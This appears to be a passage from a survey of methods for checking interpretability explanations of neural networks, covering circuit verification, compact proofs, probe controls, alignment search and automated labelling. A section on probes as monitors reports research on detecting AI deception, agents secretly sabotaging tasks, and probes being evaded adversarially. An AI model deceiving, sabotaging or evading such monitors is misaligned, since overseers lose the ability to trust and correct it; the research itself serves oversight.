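| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | the circuit has at least one node whose deletion breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | deleting any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
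| Subset-minimal | deleting any node or group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer nodes | v1 |

The paper gives v1 to v5 as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but satisfies no stricter definition. This seems to be a slip, because deleting any one of those five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example, since it needs v1 but not v6.

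Greedy search stops too early here, as it does on a network that computes 1 + 5 − 5. It deletes v6 and keeps the other five nodes regardless of the order in which it tests them, although v1 alone would be enough.

Circuits that describe different computations can all be perfect, as with Méloux and colleagues' XOR network. A verifier would certify both the circuit containing only v1, which copies x2, and the circuit made of v2 and v4, which recovers x2 from x1 and x1 XOR x2.

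### When greedy search is enough

Greedy search fails on this network because adding a node can break a working circuit. For example, v1 works alone, but v1 and v2 together don't. Hadad and colleagues call a check monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that with a monotonic check, a single greedy sweep through the components always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

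To prove this, suppose the search ends with a circuit C, but a smaller circuit inside C also passes the check. Let c be a component of C that is not in the smaller circuit. When the search tried to delete c, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, they would have passed the check, so the search would have deleted c, which contradicts c being in C.

Adding a component to a circuit can lower its ordinary faithfulness score. Certified checks can be monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after components are added. This holds if the verifier covers changed inputs and patched activations together and the patching region contains the input region. An added component takes its activation from the actual input instead of the patch. If the patches already included that activation, the verifier has already covered the case.

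This argument also depends on the assumption that activations from different inputs can always be combined into a set that some single input produces. In a network with several layers, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so combining first-layer activations from one image with second-layer activations from another will usually give a set that no image produces. The tested networks almost certainly don't satisfy the assumption exactly. Their circuits are still certified to agree with the model, but the guarantee of subset-minimality is doubtful.

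Stronger kinds of minimality require more calls to the checker:

| Algorithm | What it finds | Calls for n components | Calls for 72 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal circuit | about log₂ n | 7 |
| One greedy pass | subset-minimal circuit, if the check is monotonic | n | 72 |
| Repeated greedy passes | locally minimal circuit | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 2,628 |
| Blocking sets of up to three components | lower limit on circuit size, sometimes a smallest circuit | up to about n³/6 | up to about 62,000 |

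The certified search on CIFAR-10 averaged about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, 2,628 calls would take 30 hours and 62,000 would take about a month, though the last algorithm can run its calls in parallel.

A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. Suppose a circuit needs A, and also needs either B or C. The blocking sets are then {A} and {B, C}, and a smallest circuit is A and B. The algorithm collects small blocking sets and finds the smallest group of components that includes a member of each. If the verifier certifies this group as a circuit, no smaller circuit exists. Otherwise, the group's size is still a lower limit on the size of any circuit. Both conclusions assume monotonicity.

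Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, and the greedy circuit sometimes matched the lower limit. However, the smallest circuit need not be unique. In the example, A and C would work just as well.

### Certifying stability in larger models

The largest network in these experiments has 72 filters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) scales to large image classifiers and GPT-2 small by certifying an easier property, that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples in the dataset.

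They run an existing search on many random subsets of the data and count how often it selects each component. A component that the search almost always selects goes into the circuit, one that it almost never selects stays out, and the method abstains on the rest. If the required share is τ and each example has a probability p of deletion, the decisions hold for any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The guarantee is statistical, because it relies on a finite number of subsets.

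The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate than those from the ordinary searches, so removing unstable components seems useful. But stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a search that ignored the data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would still be certified as perfectly stable.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A circuit certificate does not show that anyone understands the circuit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by how much it helps to prove something about the model. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation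 should allow a much shorter proof of a lower bound close to that accuracy.

The explanation was that the model's single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47.

Each proof combines a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture and a record of running that program on one model's weights. The length of this record is used as the length of the proof. The "cubic" proof splits the model into separate paths and shows that if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the related inputs. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended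 to.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by a further 25 points.

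Gross and colleagues describe their method as "pessimal ablation". For everything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the values that would lower the model's performance most, which removes the need to choose between zero, mean and resampling ablation. The method is fully sound regardless of who or what proposed the explanation, because a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers found by other methods.

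The score still depends on how well the proof is constructed, as well as on understanding. The algebraic trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation, although the basic explanation was the same. The trick relies on knowing that some components barely vary, but someone with the right explanation could easily have missed it. A weak guarantee may therefore reflect a clumsy proof rather than a wrong explanation. Gross and colleagues also directly tested the link between the guarantee and faithfulness. Some of their proofs treat an attention matrix as if it had a single pattern, and the guarantee was generally better for models where this was closer to the truth. In the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how close this approximation was explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

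Compact proofs have helped with a dispute over how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed and turned their own explanation into a verifier. The verifier builds an idealised model from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer scores above the others in that model, and compares this margin with the most the real network could deviate from the model.

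For the rearrangements of five objects, the verifier ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This favours the new explanation, at least for that 45% of networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the proof may be too loose.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains why the method measures an explanation's length as well as its accuracy. Earlier researchers had described part of a network that does modular addition by listing its outputs for every input, which was correct but as long as what it described.

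### Noise without structure

The main obstacle is the small errors left over when an explanation doesn't fit the weights exactly. Suppose a proof has to allow for 100 errors of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But without information about the signs, the proof has to allow for a total of 10.

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem when approximating a product of four matrices. Approximating the whole product gave a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have taken less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One solution they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with the heuristic arguments that ARC, which funded the project, is trying to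 develop.

Depth makes the problem worse, because if each layer can double the errors it receives, an error in the first layer can grow about a thousandfold over the next ten. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a compact proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. This would remove the need to write a proof by hand for every model. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds on single multilayer perceptrons were informative, but the errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model.

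The researchers then used part of the proof's error as a penalty in training new crosscoders, which made the features interact less. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, one of these crosscoders retained 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. The proof method therefore helped guide the search for explanations, although it was too slow and its bounds too loose to evaluate them.

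### The comparison with software

Formal verification has advanced much faster for ordinary programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had also worked on the first compact proofs. As with Lean, nobody has to trust the model that writes the proofs.

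The same approach might help with neural networks, since writing a new proof for each model is slow. But one advantage of software that a better prover wouldn't supply is a clear specification. The libraries already had tests that feed them random inputs and look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these tests never crash on inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a particular processor and operating system. That is close to what users of the software want to know. For a neural network, proving that a circuit's output stays within δ of the model's is far from showing that the circuit recognises birds.

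The other advantage is that people can change the program. When Claude found a bug that made a property false, it could sometimes fix the bug and then prove the property. Someone who fails to prove an explanation of a trained network can change the explanation or retrain the network, but a retrained network may need a different explanation.

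## Control experiments on learned probes

A probe gives less direct evidence about a network than formal verification, which starts from a precise statement about it. Training the probe is the search, and measuring its accuracy on new examples is the evaluation, but that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. A powerful probe can compute the property it is meant to detect in the activations. For example, if a network's first layer only copies the pixels of a photo, a probe that is a good image classifier could detect cats from this layer with high accuracy, although the layer has done nothing to recognise them. Testing the probe on new photos wouldn't expose the mistake of crediting the layer, because the probe itself has learned to recognise cats.

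Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same kind of probe a second task that the network can't have learned. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to memorise a tag for every word. They define

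selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its extra power mostly helped it memorise words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help, and it lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

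Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes on the first layer may be more accurate only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task would simply memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags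 comes only from the probe. This doubt seems justified, because a probe can memorise tags more easily if the activations make each word easy to identify.

A control task also has to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

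### Charging for the probe

One can add a probe's complexity to its score instead of comparing the probe with a control. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

A good probe makes the labels cheap to send. If it gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 90% and 6.6 bits for p = 1%. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags costs about 5.5 bits. But Bob needs the probe too, and there are two ways to charge for it:

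- **Variational code.** Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise cost little.
- **Online code.** Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob train identical probes on these labels and use them to encode the next 0.1%. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The code is short if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples.

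Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags. The table shows the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for them. Of the ten combinations of probe size and depth tested at this layer, eight gave misleadingly higher accuracy on the random tags, but the code was never shorter for them. The variational method also removes unnecessary neurons. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the layer 1 probe kept 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

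Code length also separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, the probe's accuracy on a larger set of part-of-speech examples fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The online code grew by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

A short code, like high accuracy, doesn't show that the network uses the property. In the network with two equal bits, a probe for x2 would give a very short code, although the network uses x1.

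### Removing the property

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as in amnesic probing. If a linear probe reads the property along some direction, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, removal leaves (0, 4).

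A drop in performance after removing a probe's direction doesn't prove that the property mattered, because the same direction may carry other information that the network relies on. Comparing the drop with the drop from removing random directions helps a little. If performance doesn't drop, the property may still matter, because the network may have a second copy of it or other components may compensate.

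Removal also doesn't show what the network does with the property. To learn that, researchers need to give the property a different value and predict the result.

### Distributed alignment search

Interchange interventions do this, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping neurons one at a time can miss it. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns where the variable is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure:

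1. An invertible alignment map turns the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which supposedly hold the algorithm's variable.
2. The method replaces those numbers with their values on another input.
3. The inverse map turns the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.

Gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's output after the swap is the one that the algorithm predicts.

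Suppose a variable is stored as the sum of two neurons. The map turns their activations into a sum and a difference, which is a rotation apart from a scale factor. On one input the activations are (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. On another they are (5, 1), with a sum of 6. Replacing the first input's sum with 6 and keeping its difference of 2 gives new activations of (2, 4). Swapping either neuron alone would have changed the difference too.

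The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The original paper found perfect alignments for two small tasks, deciding whether objects are equal and deciding whether one word implies another. Closer inspection showed that the variable in the word task consisted of separate representations of the individual words, which the perfect score had not revealed.

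The search has the same weakness as training a probe. It optimises nearly the same score that researchers then report, and a powerful map could itself perform the algorithm's computation.

### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this weakness is fatal if the map can be any invertible function. Some map then aligns the network perfectly with any algorithm, under five assumptions:

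- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task, so its normal outputs match the algorithm's.

Roughly, this is because a swap combines numbers from two inputs, and usually no single input produces that combination. The inverse map can therefore turn that combination into any activations, including ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts, so in effect the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

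The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one if we ignore rounding. The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that solve the same task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues studied by experiment.

The first task was to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), where each letter stands for a list of four numbers. Rotations aligned a small trained network with the obvious algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third layer. A flexible nonlinear map aligned them nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

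The second task, name completion, used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although only the two larger models learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training.

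A third experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The expressions "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first, rotations scored about 100% for the first and 75% for the second. When they trained a network to use the second, rotations scored about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. Nonlinear maps, which allow a more powerful search, scored nearly 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so they missed a difference that rotations could detect.

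But a map that exists may be impossible to find in practice. On the equality task, one candidate algorithm stored the first list and computed everything else from it. Even nonlinear maps scored only about 50% for this algorithm. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, probably because they were too small for the complicated function the theorem requires.

### Ways to restrain the map

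Testing on new inputs can help reveal whether a learned map has memorised its training data. The name-completion test used new sentences but allowed names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100% and linear ones did reasonably well. These results strongly suggest that the map for the untrained model had memorised the names.

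Testing on new inputs doesn't detect a map that has learned a general rule, though. In the equality task, the lists were random numbers, so practically every test input was new, and random networks still scored over 80%. New inputs also didn't help determine which of the two logical expressions a trained network used.

Another remedy is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They note that a rotation was enough for a network trained on the equality task, and that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. They argue that the choice of maps should depend on what people want from an explanation, and recommend studying that choice alongside generalisation and prediction.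 For example, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, restricted the search to a small subspace of the activations and could then make a model give the answer they chose in 94.8% of held-out requests. This is good evidence that they can control the model, but weaker evidence about how it normally reaches its answers.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can also wrongly connect two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and another, n, makes the next verb plural if it is positive. The network never uses g to choose the verb.

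A linear map can turn the subject's gender g and number n into the values g and n − g. For a sentence about a man, with g = −1 and n = −1, these values are −1 and 0. Replacing the first value with +1, taken from a sentence about a woman, and then inverting the map gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The map alone creates this link, but the swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

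The researchers found such a map in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions. They proved that such linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The same kind of map found a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B that rotations had failed to find, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Swapping the variable changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. But the researchers could also train maps that used the carry information to change the answer by other amounts, which no sensible method of addition would do. Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average,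 with a spread of 0.13 points. The two dimensions may matter slightly, and the model may partly compensate for their loss, but they clearly aren't essential for carrying. As *Parasite Features* acknowledges, the model could still represent the carry step nonlinearly somewhere else.

The remaining option is to penalize the map's complexity. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned name completion, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, and linear maps were nearly perfect only at the end of training. So the simplest map that works seems to provide some information about the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. A code length would measure both in bits, but someone would still have to decide in advance which maps get short codes, which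 requires an assumption about how networks store information.

### Probes as monitors

Some researchers want to use probes to detect deception while a model is running. For this purpose, it matters less whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. The probe mainly has to work on kinds of deception that weren't in its training data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which linear probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on held-out strategic deception. In the paper's own experiments, however, two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples of a compliant model scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials. The probe that scored 0.080 did far worse than guessing, so it usually had truth and falsehood reversed.

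This would make sense if the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. That answer matches the truth when the model is truthful and becomes its opposite when the model lies, so including deceptive examples in the training data separates the two. In one set of tests, probes trained on this mixture scored 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on compliant examples scored close to zero. The mixture-trained probes also worked on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely on all of these trials.

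Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a single probe can detect every kind of deception. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while using a different probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probe for each type after seeing the results. In experiments with synthetic data, they could approach this limit if they knew the type in advance, but someone monitoring a real system may not know it.

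The most encouraging result comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes on up to 152,980 examples to detect falsehoods. It then tested them on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents secretly try to sabotage a task. Although SHADE-Arena is quite different from the training data, the probes had a higher AUROC than the other monitors for two of the three largest models.

None of these results guarantees that a model trained to evade a probe would fail to do so. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which probes that judge each token separately became highly vulnerable in adversarial settings, though some other designs held up.

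### The price of a flexible search

The union bound for circuits also applies to probes. If a code agreed in advance describes a probe in b bits, the search could have chosen among at most 2^b probes of that length. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a 100-bit probe then needs a perfect score on about 7,200 new examples, and a 10,000-bit probe needs one on about 693,000. An unrestricted alignment map can need a description of any length, so no number of successful swaps is enough. A passing score therefore means little unless researchers limit or penalize the explanation's complexity.

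Even then, the bound covers only new examples from the same source. The truth probes were linear, but the one that scored 0.080 needed examples in which the model lied, so additional compliant examples wouldn't have fixed it.

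## Audits of language models that write, score and test explanations

To train a probe, someone has to choose a property in advance. A language model can propose the property and describe it in a sentence. Language models can also score such sentences and run experiments on the network, so they can now both search for explanations and check them. Researchers rarely know the right explanation, so it is hard to judge how well the models do this.

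### Labels for neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to label individual neurons of GPT-2 and to predict each neuron's activations on a text from its label. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with them, because correlation does not depend on scale, while a prediction of 0, 5, 5 and 0 has a correlation of 0.58.

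In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that the labels describe only correlations with the input. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences.

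Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they collected sentences containing something it covers and other sentences that activate the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of what their labels covered, and the labels missed half of what activated the neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on a "Thursday" but did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia.

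The original score was also a poor guide to which of these labels were better, since its correlation with the audit's results was −0.1. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, so this doesn't show that the score is useless over its whole range. But the score used only ten texts per neuron, five of which contained the neuron's strongest activations, so a label writer can get high scores for false labels.

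Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network used the neurons as the labels implied. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace.

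On most tasks, intervening on neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as intervening on randomly chosen ones. Choosing by label did better than chance for numbers, but still far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations correlated most with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. So the network had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by label mostly missed them.

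Better labels might not have helped much with single neurons, though. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. They also found many labels too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

### Cheaper scores

Researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which can number in the millions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that writing a million labels with their method would cost $200. Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so they proposed several cheaper scores:

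- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and says which texts should activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees texts with some tokens marked, and says whether the marks match the label.
- **Surprisal.** The score measures whether the label makes the activating texts easier for a language model to predict.
- **Embedding.** A small model measures how similar the label is to each text.

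Scoring a label in more than one way can show what it leaves out. For example, a label that lists the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

These scores include texts that don't activate the feature, which simulation scoring had mostly neglected. Such texts matter because a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a label correctly identifies every active context but wrongly includes 1% of the inactive ones. It would be 99.5% accurate on a test with equal numbers of both. But in 10,000 ordinary contexts with one active case, it would flag about 101, of which about 100 would be wrong.

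Paulo and colleagues also proposed an intervention score for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One such feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple pattern in the input predicts when it is active. To score a label, they change the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that a second language model assigns to the label. They compare only interventions of the same strength, because a very strong one can force the model to write the same words every time, which are trivial to label. Using this score, they found features that they had not identified with the other scores.

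### Trained and random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control similar to Conmy and colleagues' tests on reset networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

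In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between them was larger in the smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word's representation in the trained network with random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The labels for random networks may have been correct. Even with random weights, a network's activations depend on which word it receives, so a feature can respond to one particular word and its label can name that word. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

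Heap and colleagues found that a simpler measure did separate trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks, which suggests increasingly abstract features, but stayed low in random networks.

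### Models trained to describe activations

The newest methods train a language model to read activations directly. An activation oracle receives activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its models on about a million examples, which took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

An oracle may answer correctly for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. The answer would then reveal nothing about what the network had computed. Similarly, a powerful probe can itself compute a result that is then attributed to the network.

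To avoid this, researchers can train a model to keep a secret word that never appears in its output, and test whether the oracle finds it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used this task to compare five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. When the oracle answered freely, the best estimate was based on how often twenty sampled answers agreed, and tuning it took only five known words. But calibration on secret words may not carry over to questions about a model's motives, where the correct answers are unknown.

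Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbaliser to turn an activation into text, and a reconstructor to turn the text back into an activation. They report the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

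Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The verbaliser searches for explanations and the reconstructor checks them. Since both are trained for the same goal, they could develop a private code, as jointly trained selectors and classifiers do. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Afterwards, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the score probably doesn't depend much on a hidden code.

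The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

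Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness is inherent in the method. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description can still be wrong. They prefer to test explanations by intervening on the original network, because an intervention can refute an explanation even when the reconstruction succeeds.

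In one of their interventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

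In another experiment, Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a hint that even numbers earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and altering the activations to match, made Opus give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influenced the choice, but note that they might only have represented the instructions. Their objection seems right, since the intervention would have the same effect whether the activations represented a belief or only the instructions.

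The method is more convincing as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

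### When reconstruction and usefulness diverge

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful to auditors, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model had to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests that the descriptions contain more than a copy of the text, although the verbaliser is also a language model and might have made some of the inferences itself.

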